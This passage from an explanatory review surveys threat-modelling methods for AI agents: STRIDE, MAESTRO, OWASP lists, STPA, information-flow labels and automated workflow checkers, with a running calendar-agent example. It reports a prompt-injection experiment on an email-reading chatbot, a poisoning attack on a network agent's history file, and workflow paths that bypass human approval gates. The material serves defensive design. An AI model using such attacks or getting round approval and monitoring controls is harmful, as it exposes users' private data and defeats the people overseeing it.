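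Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. About 80% of the attempts succeeded, and they scored the risk at 4 × 5 = 20, or critical. They then stripped formatting code from the retrieved documents and put labels around the emails to mark them as customers' text. The success rate fell to 15%, and they lowered the score to 2 × 5 = 10, or medium.

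"Medium" seems generous, because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

Ten emails would therefore bring the attacker back to the original 80%. The percentages are weak evidence about current models because the chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, which is small and now old. The scores also depend on judgement. If another analyst had rated the likelihood 3 instead of 2, the remaining risk would have been 15, which is high. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge this problem and plan a study with several assessors.

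### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) considered STRIDE a good starting point but thought it left out too much. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation, he wrote that its gaps included attacks on machine learning, the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents, and interactions between agents. He found similar gaps in five other methods. His alternative, MAESTRO, stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome.

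| Layer | In the calendar agent | Threats Huang lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Inputs designed to fool the model, theft of the model, hidden triggers, working out what was in its training data, poisoned training data, repurposing the model |
| 2. Data operations | The calendar | Poisoned, stolen or altered data, reconstruction of the model or its training data, loss of access to data, hostile content in a retrieval system |
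| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the loop and calls the tools | Compromised components, backdoors, malicious inputs, supply-chain attacks, overload, agents that evade the framework's controls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | Compromised software packages, attacks on the system that manages the servers, altered set-up scripts, overload, hijacked computing power, spread from one server to another |
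| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Manipulated test results, compromised monitoring tools, overload, evasion of detection, private data in logs, falsified logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI that guards the agent | Security agents that attackers poison, evade, take over or copy, breaches of regulations, bias, decisions nobody can explain |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The user, the attendees and any other agents | Malicious agents, impersonation, stolen identities, tool misuse, changed goals, manipulated reviews, registries, searches and prices, weak integrations, flaws specific to an industry, actions nobody can trace, inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do |

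The seven lists contain 50 threats. Many don't apply to the calendar agent, which isn't for sale in a marketplace and probably has no AI guarding it. Prompt injection isn't an entry in any of the lists. Huang mentions it later, as a threat to chatbots that accept a wide range of inputs. A reviewer who used only the lists would have to recognise it under tool misuse or changed goals.

A team using MAESTRO first sorts the parts of its system into the layers and chooses the relevant threats from each layer's list. It then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. Huang gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The team then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, plans and implements mitigations, and keeps watching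 for new threats.

The calendar agent's log is a simple case of a threat that crosses layers. If the log records everything `list_events` returns, private appointments pass from the calendar in layer 2 to the logs in layer 5, where the people who maintain the agent can read them. A STRIDE reviewer would find the same leak if the log was in the diagram. Designers often leave logs out, and going through the layers would remind them to include them. But Huang doesn't explain how to search for cross-layer threats systematically. The seven layers form 21 pairs, and for each pair the team has to work out for itself how a problem in one layer might affect the other.

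### OWASP's threat lists

While MAESTRO is organised by the parts of a system, OWASP organises its list of 17 agent threats around six questions. A reviewer asks whether the agent:

- decides its own steps
- relies on stored memory
- uses tools
- relies on authentication
- needs people in order to work
- works with other agents.

For the calendar agent, only the last answer is no. That answer removes three threats, such as false messages between agents, and leaves 14. The reviewer can also drop attacks through agent-generated code, because this agent doesn't write or run code.

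OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) combines the two approaches. It applies OWASP's threats to systems of several agents, using MAESTRO's layers to organise the search, and adds many new threats, numbered up to T47.

*Case Studies*, a page in an online playbook based on the guide, summarises its three examples. In one, an agent handles employees' expense claims and looks up company policy in a document collection. The most dangerous failure starts when the model invents a rule. The search then finds a passage that appears to support the rule, and the agent approves a claim it should have rejected. The failure runs through layers 1, 2 and 3, and each step looks reasonable given the one before. In another example, a cryptocurrency agent gets stuck in a loop, much like the calendar agent that keeps rescheduling, but it submits transactions and pays a fee each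 time.

The same threat number can mean different things in different documents. In the April 2025 guide, T16 is model inconsistency, such as an agent approving a receipt once and flagging the same receipt the next time. In version 1.1 of OWASP's main threat list, from December 2025, T16 is abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate. T17 also has two meanings. A team should therefore name each threat in its design documents instead of giving only the number.

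OWASP (2025) released version 1.1 together with a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In November 2026, the multi-agent guide was still at version 1.0. That month, OWASP published the second version of *Securing Agentic Applications*, a separate guide with technical advice for developers. The first version came out in July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*.

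### A test on a network-monitoring agent

*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. The agent records traffic, measures delays and looks for signs of an attack. A language model interprets the results and suggests responses, which human operators see on a dashboard. The agent keeps a history file of past attacks, which it uses to decide how long to record traffic when something looks wrong.

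Zambare and colleagues identified ten threats and scored each one by rating its likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3, then multiplying the three ratings. Resource exhaustion, or overloading the agent, got the maximum score of 27. Poisoning the agent's stored knowledge got 9, tied for the lowest.

Zambare and colleagues then tried both attacks. To overload the agent, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but under attack updates took more than 13 seconds. To poison the agent's knowledge, they added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the history file. The agent inferred that the network was in serious danger and recorded traffic for longer. In one example before the change, it had chosen to record for 34 seconds. The larger recordings slowed its analysis and used a lot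 of memory and processing power, though the researchers don't give figures for either.

The history-file attack shows how a threat can cross layers. False data in layer 2 changed a decision in layer 3, which overloaded the machine in layer 4. The attack also casts doubt on the scores, because one of the lowest-scoring threats led to the highest-scoring one. Poisoning scored only 9 because Zambare and colleagues rated it hard to exploit, but they also describe the attack as low-effort. It took a few false entries in a text file, although a real attacker would first need a way to change that file.

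The layers were not easy to apply consistently either. Two tables in the paper give the main layer for each threat, and they disagree on four of the ten threats. For example, one puts supply-chain attacks in layer 6 and the other puts them in layer 2.

Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents, but they didn't try it on this agent. Both attacks fit easily into STRIDE's categories, one as denial of service and the other as tampering with a data store. A reviewer with a diagram could have asked who had write access to the history file and whether the recording time was limited.

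### Does STRIDE still work for agents?

Some of Huang's criticism concerns threats that STRIDE doesn't mention, which a team can add. Leath and Huang (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. They argue that STRIDE works well when trust boundaries stay in the same place, but an agent's model decides which boundaries to cross while it is running. A single message could lead the agent to read a file, query a database and send the results to an outside address.

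Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a post by a security company, replies that "AI doesn’t break STRIDE". It blames the assumption that each part of a system has one fixed role. An agent is a process, but it can also store data, pass data along and act like a user. The post illustrates this with an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles. Replacing it with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE is enough.

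Bishop Fox recommends using MAESTRO as well once the agent can deal with outside vendors. In its analysis of that version, one problem is an agent with permission to change the database of travel approvals. Bishop Fox classifies this as both a layer 4 problem under MAESTRO and tampering under STRIDE, so either method would have found it.

The reply to Leath and Huang seems largely right for an agent with a fixed set of tools. The model chooses which boundaries to cross, but only from those the designers gave it. If the diagram includes every tool call the agent could make, and the reviewers treat the model as both a process and a possibly hostile outsider, STRIDE's questions still make sense. The reply is weaker for agents that can run any code or find new tools through MCP, because nobody can draw all their data flows in advance.

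Even with a better diagram, reviewers apply STRIDE to one part at a time, so they need something like an attack tree or a tool graph to see how several permitted actions add up to a leak. Some failures also fit STRIDE's categories poorly. A Cloud Security Alliance post compares the categories with OWASP's agent threats and concludes that many of the threats fit but "a substantial portion" do not. For those, it uses additional categories such as misunderstanding, where a model misjudges a situation because it lacks context.

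### Too many threats to read

A team that used all these lists would have a lot of work to do. OWASP chose not to follow a formal method in its own threat list, partly because it says such methods can create "cognitive barriers" for newcomers. Leath and Huang report that most teams they have worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their old code scanners. The *Overview* of the playbook based on OWASP's guide calls MAESTRO "likely overkill" for a simple request to a model that has no tools, memory or autonomy.

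Automated tools can still produce long lists. Leath's tool, TITO, scans an agent's code and sorts the threats it finds by MAESTRO layer. In an agent with five tools, it found nine threats and made 204 recommendations, or about 23 per threat. Ranking the recommendations helped, since encrypting data and managing passwords and keys properly would have addressed nearly half the threats.

STRIDE has the same problem on a larger system. The email-processing system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. It would need 166 checks, counted the same way as the calendar agent's 41. A team with little time could start with the agent itself and the data flows that cross a trust boundary. For the calendar agent, that would be six checks on the agent and three on each tool's data flow, or 15 of the 41.

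Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also asked seven of the system's developers what would make the three methods usable in their work. The developers wanted templates, checklists, a short training session and a connection to the ticket system they already used. They had read a report on the results but had not applied the methods themselves, so their answers are first impressions. Their ratings suggest that developers can't easily tell when a list of threats is incomplete. They scored the STRIDE-based method higher than ADMIn for finding important threats, although it had missed prompt injection, which ADMIn had found.

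## How are harms found when there is no attacker?

A reviewer using STRIDE or MAESTRO looks mainly for things an attacker could do. Safety engineers begin with the harm and work back to its causes, which may or may not include an attacker. They use the word "hazard" for a system state or behaviour that can lead to a loss.

Hazards can exist even when nothing is broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought Washington State's ferries to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The devices and the ferries were all working, but the ferries moved parked cars whose engines were off, so the devices disabled the cars, which then had to wait for tow trucks.

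Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, trace an accident back to the parts that failed, but here no part had failed. Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and on autonomous vehicles. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem. They look for ways someone or something could give the wrong command, or fail to give the right one, often for lack of information.

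### Losses, hazards and control

The first step is to list the losses, meaning anything the people involved would find unacceptable. For the calendar agent, these might be a leak of private information and a missed meeting. The analysts then identify the hazards, which are states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. If an email about the medical appointment reaches a colleague who deletes it unread, no loss has occurred, but the hazard has, because the colleague could have read about an event that didn't concern them. The designers can control what the email contains, but not whether the colleague opens it.

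Turning a hazard around gives a constraint, such as "people can read the details only of events they attend".

In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who can command what and which information comes back. Commands point down and feedback points up. For the calendar agent, the user sits above the agent, and the agent above the calendar. The user gives commands by editing events and answering the agent's proposals. The agent changes the calendar with `update_event`, directs the attendees with `send_email`, and gets feedback from `list_events`.

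Many of these arrows also appear in the data flow diagram, but the control structure makes missing feedback easier to spot. The user is responsible for the agent's emails but doesn't see them. The agent can't read email, so it can't detect when one of its messages bounces.

### Unsafe tool calls

The third step is to consider how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. The last applies only to commands with a duration, such as braking. A tool call like `send_email` has no meaningful duration, which leaves three columns for the calendar agent:

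| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` | Two important meetings still clash when they are about to start | The agent moves a job interview to make room for a routine meeting | The agent moves a meeting after people have set off for it |
| `send_email` | The agent moves a meeting without telling an attendee | The email includes details of an event that the recipient isn't attending | The email announces a new time before the user has agreed to it |

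Each entry in the table needs a context in which the command is unsafe, because no designer would include a command that was always unsafe. Analysts keep an entry even if the design already has a safeguard against it, since the safeguard might fail. This is sensible for agents whose main safeguard is a person clicking "approve".

In the fourth step, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur. For example, an attendee might never hear that a meeting has moved because the developer's standing instructions don't mention notifications, or because the agent's context wrongly indicates that it already sent one. The agent might also send the email to an old address, with the bounce message going to an inbox the agent can't read. In that last case the agent gave the right command but it had no effect, so the analysts have to examine what happens after each tool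 call as well as before it.

The work grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. They use a language model to draft them.

Analysts can apply the same reasoning to the organisation around an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that runs coding agents internally. One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, needs only a written account of how a system is supposed to operate. Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from AI companies' published safety frameworks and from regulations. In those documents, they found a named role with authority to expand an agent's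 deployment but none with authority to reduce it. Companies may well have assigned that authority without publishing it.

Carlucci and colleagues also warn that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. The written steps do let other people inspect those judgements.

### From two losses to two rules

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents, using the calendar agent as their example. They identify the groups of people the agent affects, work out what each group values, and define damage to each of those values as a loss. They then ask which behaviours could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent them. Finally, they turn each requirement into a rule that software can check.

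| Step | The user | The other attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | A leak of private information | Late news of a change |
| Behaviour | An email includes private information | The agent changes an event without promptly telling people |
| Requirement | Emails include only essential event details unless the user authorises more | After changing an event, the agent promptly notifies all the other attendees |
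| Rule | `send_email` must exclude data that is private to the recipient | One `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event` |

The privacy rule treats all details of an event as private from anyone who isn't attending it. This is cruder than the requirement, since it protects a lunch booking as strictly as a medical appointment. But ordinary software can enforce it by comparing the recipient with the list of attendees. The rule doesn't need a model to recognise a sensitive event from its title, which is where Doshi and colleagues expect a model-based check to fail.

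Their published analysis is shorter than full STPA. It goes from losses to behaviours without a control structure or a table of unsafe commands. Those steps could have revealed a gap in the notification rule. If an email bounces, the agent has still followed the rule by calling `send_email`, but the attendee doesn't know about the change.

### How labels spread and block a flow

The privacy rule is an example of information flow control, in which software labels data, keeps the labels on it as it moves, and blocks any flow that breaks a rule. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the labels most often record confidentiality, meaning how secret the data is, and integrity, meaning how much the system can trust it.

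When a model reads several items together, the software has to combine their labels. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling agents' data flows, uses this formula:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

R is the set of people who may read an item, and t is its level of trust. The combined data may go only to people who were allowed to read both items, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trusted one. Suppose `list_events` returns three events, with trust marked as 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted:

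| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Medical appointment | User | 1 |
| Meeting with Bob | User, Bob | 1 |
| Stranger's invitation | User, stranger | 0 |
| All three together | User | 0 |

If the agent now tries to email Bob, the software blocks the call because Bob isn't a permitted reader of the combined data. This prevents the medical leak, but it also blocks an email that contains only "Our meeting is now at 3 pm", which Bob needs to receive. If the designers had also required trusted data for every `update_event` call, one invitation from a stranger would stop the agent from moving any meeting.

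The software is this strict because it can't determine which inputs influenced the model's output. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, the only safe assumption at present is that all the restrictions on the inputs also apply to the output. Restrictions therefore accumulate until the agent can do very little, a problem known as label creep.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulations of how far better design can reduce label creep. Some features of how a system's parts were connected correlated very strongly with the loss of usefulness, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.96. The number of agents and how tools were divided among them also mattered. A team can decide all of this before writing code. But no arrangement prevented the loss completely, so designers also need declassification,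 a way to remove labels when it is safe.

The calendar agent, for example, chose 3 pm because of the medical appointment, so on a literal reading of Doshi and colleagues' rule, even the new time derives from private information. The user therefore has to permit the agent to share the time, even if the appointment's title is hidden from the model. One workable design would treat the user's "yes" to the proposal as permission to share only the new time, which ordinary code could then insert into a fixed email template.

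### Four levels of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues sort data flows and sequences of tool calls into four tiers, so that the user doesn't have to approve everything:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The software always refuses | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | The agent has to do it | After `update_event`, each attendee gets an email |
| Allowlist | The agent may proceed without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
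| Confirmation | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

In the conversation that leaked the medical appointment, these rules would have made the agent get the user's confirmation before including anything private in the email.

The tiers can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, blocking `send_email` whenever `list_events` has already run. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and it is required to send emails after moving a meeting, so it could never move a meeting without breaking one of the two rules. A team should check that at least one useful sequence of calls satisfies all the rules.

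The mustlist is also harder to enforce than the blocklist. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that permits a tool call only if it and the calls before it could begin an approved sequence. Such software could refuse a second `update_event` until the agent had sent the emails about the first. But if the model stopped after moving the meeting, there would be no further call to refuse, and nobody would get an email. A designer could avoid this by replacing the two tools with one that moves a meeting and notifies its attendees.

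### Where the labels come from

None of this works unless the data has labels, and MCP tools currently provide little information for labelling it. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four optional hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Any hint the developer leaves out defaults to the worst case. No hint covers confidentiality. GitHub and OpenAI had co-written a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, but it was still a draft.

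Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every MCP server to label its tools with at least three things: what the tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A label could also be "unsure". Software could then use the labels to block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and to ask the user when it is unclear whether something is personal information.

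Compulsory labels can still be false. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When a guarantee is needed, the Model Context Protocol project recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in a restricted environment). Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels.

The calendar agent also needs labels on individual events. A single label on `list_events` would have to cover both medical appointments and team meetings, so the cautious choice would be to mark everything private. The existing hints describe whole tools, and in March the protocol's contributors were still discussing whether to add labels to the results that tools return. Agent developers can already try finer labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework, through an experimental feature announced in May that labels each piece of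 content (Microsoft, 2026). The feature is based on *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

### The Alloy check

Doshi and colleagues tested whether their rules would work together by describing the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. They included the tools, the messages between the tools, and labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as any state in which private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searched for a sequence of steps that would cause a leak.

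Without the rules, the analyser quickly found leaks, including private data in an outgoing email, but it found none once the rules and confirmation steps were in place. It still found safe sequences in which the agent created an event, moved it and emailed the participants, so the rules did not prevent leaks simply by blocking every action.

The evidence from Doshi and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that violations "cannot occur with the given tools". The analyser checks every sequence up to a fixed size but none beyond it, and the paper doesn't give the limit. If the limit were ten steps, for example, the analyser would miss a leak that took eleven. The check also assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't show what would happen if a server marked a private event as public.

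The check also didn't involve a working agent. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls, so they couldn't measure how often the rules would interrupt legitimate work. The result is useful evidence that the rules are consistent and allow the agent to take some actions.

### Failures between people and agents

Labels and rules constrain what an agent does, but harm can also come from how people respond to the agent. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn examine the points where information passes between a person and a machine. They draw each side's work as a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and mark where the loops meet. At each meeting point, they adapt a general list of failures to the job and trace the causes and effects through the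 diagram.

For each exchange, they consider whether people use the machine's output as its designers intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. They also consider how the output itself could go wrong. It might be inaccurate or biased, vary when the input stays the same, change sharply after a small change in the input, convey the wrong level of confidence, or get much worse in unfamiliar conditions.

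Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented air traffic control assistant that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. A controller who can't understand a recommendation in time might follow it anyway (misuse) or learn to ignore the assistant (disuse). They trace this problem back to two possible causes: unusual data, and a recommended order that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Their suggested remedies include training and watching for unusual patterns in which recommendations controllers accept. They did not test the method on a real system, so the example shows how to use it but not how much it would find.

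La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) examined the risks of workplace agents across many occupations in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, and prompted the model gpt-4o-mini to generate up to five ways an agent could cause harm in each task. The prompt covered the agent itself, the people working with it and the wider effects, and the model generated 8,356 scenarios.

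Erroneous actions by the agent were the largest category, at 30.6% of the scenarios. Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop checking the agent's work, was second at 21.3%. In 97% of the erosion scenarios, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. This is a problem for any design that relies on human approval, because the person's checking may get worse the longer the agent performs well. For example, someone who has accepted fifty sensible proposals from a calendar agent may not read the next one carefully.

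These percentages describe what one small model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. To check the scenarios, they had 45 workers in ten occupations each rate the plausibility of ten from their own job, and the average was 4.03 out of 5. But workers in the same occupation rated the same ten, so they covered only 100 different scenarios, or about 1% of the total. A second model rated the full set and gave a higher average, 4.81. Plausibility is also a fairly easy test, since a list of plausible harms can still omit important ones.

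### What STPA and attack-centred methods miss

La Malfa and colleagues' final list of categories includes geopolitical and security risks, but none of their 8,356 generated scenarios fell into that category. They created it only after adding reports of real incidents.

STPA can cover attacks. For each scenario, Leveson and Thomas add the question of whether an adversary could cause it, for example by faking or blocking feedback. But STPA doesn't come with a list of attack techniques. An analyst who didn't know that an image in an email can carry data to an outside server would probably not think of it. STPA also starts from the losses people have listed. If the calendar agent's users and attendees care about privacy and punctuality, the analysts might never consider an attacker who uses the agent to send spam to strangers.

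STRIDE has a different weakness, which is that its six categories offer little help in finding cases where the agent simply does its job badly, such as not sending an email it should have sent or moving an important meeting to make room for a trivial one. A careful reviewer can still use it to find some accidents, including the medical leak and the endless rescheduling.

Each method can also expose mistakes in the other's fixes. Doshi and colleagues' privacy rule lets attendees see an event's details. In the calendar agent's attack tree, an outsider gets the agent to add them to a private event through `update_event`. The outsider is then an attendee, so the privacy rule no longer protects the event from them, and the notification rule requires the agent to email them. The team would therefore still need the STRIDE table's limit on `update_event`.

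## What can an algorithm check in an agent's workflow?

The methods described so far rely mostly on people reading diagrams. Software can do some of this work if a team decides in advance which steps an agent may take and in what order. The team draws a workflow graph, with steps as nodes and permitted transitions as arrows, and an algorithm searches every path.

Many developers already write such graphs without thinking of them as something to verify. Agent frameworks, code libraries for building agents, often have developers list the steps and connect them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads graphs from four of these frameworks and checks them without running the agent.

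Agentproof gives each node a type. A model node calls the language model, a tool node runs a tool, a router chooses between branches, and a human node waits for a person. It also has entry and exit nodes, and a few types for nested workflows and other details.

One example workflow sorts and replies to incoming emails. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The drafts are never sent, and no error appears. A tester would notice only after trying a normal-priority email. Agentproof finds the fault from the workflow graph and prints the path that leads to it.

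### The six structural checks

Let V be the set of nodes, E the set of arrows, v₀ the entry and F the set of exits. Reach(v₀) contains every node the agent can reach from the entry by following arrows. Back(F) contains every node with a path to an exit.

| Check | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The agent can get from the entry to every exit | F ⊆ Reach(v₀) |
| Reverse reachability | Every node the agent can get to has a way out | Reach(v₀) ⊆ Back(F) |
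| Dead ends | Every node except an exit leads somewhere | For each v ∉ F there is a u with (v, u) ∈ E |
| Router shape | Every arrow that leaves a router has a condition | If v is a router and (v, u) ∈ E, then (v, u) is conditional |
| Human gate | The workflow has at least one human node | Some v ∈ V is human |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names its tools | If v is a tool node, then T(v) ≠ ∅, where T(v) is its list of tools |

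The second and third checks find different faults. In another example workflow, several brainstorming agents take turns in a circle forever. Each agent has a next speaker, so none is a dead end, but none has a path out of the circle.

The human-gate check is weak in this form. A workflow would pass even if it asked the user to choose a font and later transferred money without asking. Agentproof's optional version is much more useful because it checks whether the agent can reach a sensitive tool without first going through a human gate.

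### Finding a way around the human gate

The stronger check has four steps:

1. List the sensitive tools.
2. Delete every human node, along with the arrows into and out of it.
3. Start at the entry and follow the remaining arrows, marking each node on the way.
4. Flag any marked node that uses a sensitive tool, and print the path to it.

If the search still gets to a sensitive tool, it has found a path with no person on it. If it doesn't, every path to those tools must go through one of the deleted nodes. In symbols, with H for the human nodes and S for the nodes that use sensitive tools, the workflow passes if

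Reach(v₀ in G − H) ∩ S = ∅

where G − H is the graph without its human nodes.

Until now the calendar agent's model has chosen its own steps. Suppose the team fixes them instead:

| Node | Type | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Entry | `list_events` |
| `list_events` | Tool | Propose |
| Propose | Model | Route |
| Route | Router | End if nothing clashes; Ask user if something does; `update_event` if the clash is less than an hour away |
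| Ask user | Human | `update_event` if the user agrees; End if not |
| `update_event` | Tool | `send_email` |
| `send_email` | Tool | End |
| End | Exit | Nothing |

Somebody added the router's third branch so the agent could deal with urgent clashes while the user was busy. The graph passes all six structural checks, and it passes the human gate check because it contains the "Ask user" node.

Now take `update_event` and `send_email` as the sensitive tools and delete Ask user. The search marks Start, `list_events`, Propose and Route. From Route it can go to End, but it can also take the urgent branch to `update_event` and then `send_email`. It flags both tools and prints the shorter path:

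Start → `list_events` → Propose → Route → `update_event`

If the team removes the urgent branch, a repeat search marks only Start, `list_events`, Propose, Route and End, so the workflow passes. The check would catch a malicious bypass equally well, provided that whoever added it couldn't also change the checker.

A pass means only that each path visits a human node. The workflow would still pass if the team had accidentally connected the user's "no" to `update_event`. The check also doesn't cover what the model writes, so the email could mention the medical appointment even after the user had approved the new time.

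Agentproof also has to recognise which nodes are human. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it looks for the word "human" in the node's name, so it would mistake Ask user for a model node and report a problem that wasn't there. Worse, a model node called `humanize_reply`, which makes emails sound friendlier, would presumably count as a human gate. Xavier and colleagues plan to use the framework's own pause markers instead.

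### Turning an ordering rule into an automaton

Moving one meeting can make it clash with another. Suppose the team handles this by adding an arrow from `send_email` back to `update_event`, so that the agent can move a second meeting. The agent still can't enter this loop without first going through Ask user, so the workflow passes the stronger gate check, even though the agent can now make any number of changes after a single "yes" from the user.

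The team needs a rule about order: each use of `update_event` requires its own approval. Software can check this with a finite automaton, which is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events happen. This rule needs three states:

| Current state | After Ask user | After `update_event` |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approved | Violation |
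| Approved | Approved | No approval |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |

The other nodes leave the state unchanged. For simplicity, the automaton treats a visit to Ask user as an approval, since the workflow ends if the user refuses.

The algorithm then searches the graph again, but keeps track of the automaton's state as well as the current node. Along one path, it finds this:

| Node | State afterwards |
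|---|---|
| Start, `list_events`, Propose, Route | No approval |
| Ask user | Approved |
| `update_event` | No approval |
| `send_email` | No approval |
| `update_event` again | Violation |

The team could fix the problem by pointing the new arrow at Propose, which would send the second change through Route and Ask user like the first.

The loop allows infinitely many paths, but the algorithm doesn't have to follow each one. What can happen next depends only on the current node and state, so the algorithm can stop whenever it meets a pair it has already seen. The number of pairs is at most

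number of nodes × number of states = 8 × 3 = 24

A clean result therefore covers paths of every length, whereas the Alloy check covered them only up to a fixed size. The algorithm raises some false alarms, because it also follows paths that the router's conditions would rule out in practice. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

Developers using Agentproof don't have to build automata by hand. They write rules in a small language with seven forms, which include "this never happens", "B must follow A" and "B must follow A within k steps", and the software translates them. It is easy to write a rule that means something other than its author intended. One of the sample rules, which Xavier and colleagues describe as requiring approval for deployments, is

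`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

By their definition, this means that an approval has to come between one deployment and the next, so a workflow that deploys only once, without approval, would pass. For the calendar agent, a rule of this form would catch the unapproved second move but miss an unapproved first one. The stronger gate check would find that first move, so a team would need both checks.

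### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had no reachable exit, one had a badly formed router and one had a tool node with no tools. Ten of the 18 failed when the researchers required a human gate.

These results show that the tool can find the kinds of faults it was built to find. The percentages don't measure how common those faults are in real systems, because Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes.

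The 55% figure is also hard to interpret, even for these 18. It comes from the weak version of the check, which counts only workflows with no human node and would miss a bypass like the calendar agent's. Some workflows also don't need a person. Xavier and colleagues judged one of the ten failures to be a false alarm, and their 75% precision figure, which excludes debatable cases, implies that only three were clear violations and the other six were debatable.

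They also wrote 15 ordering rules and tested them by searching the graphs and by simulating ten random runs of each workflow. The graph search found every violation of the "never happens" and "B must follow A" rules that appeared in the random runs, plus one that did not appear in them. All 15 rules fitted the seven forms, but the same people wrote the rules and designed the language.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, hundreds of times larger than any of the 18 workflows. A team could run them after every edit to the workflow.

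### Following data into the tools

Agentproof checks the order of steps but not what data moves between them. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks both. It reads an agent's source code and builds a dependency graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and controls such as approval steps. Three kinds of arrows show which parts belong together, which part can run next, and where data can go.

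In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. The agents share a memory. An ordinary code analyser would miss most of these connections, because the developer sets them up by passing lists of tools and agents to the framework rather than by having one function call another. AgentFlow therefore has to account for how each framework uses these lists, and it recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks.

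To find risky designs, it looks for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions:

- data can flow from p to a, possibly through other agents
- a can cause c to run, directly or through other agents
- a can supply the data that c acts on.

The calendar agent would probably match, with `send_email` as the sensitive tool, because the model reads the prompt and writes the email. The search, as Wang and colleagues define it, also matches tools behind an approval step. A match therefore shows that text could influence a sensitive tool, and someone still has to decide whether the existing controls are good enough.

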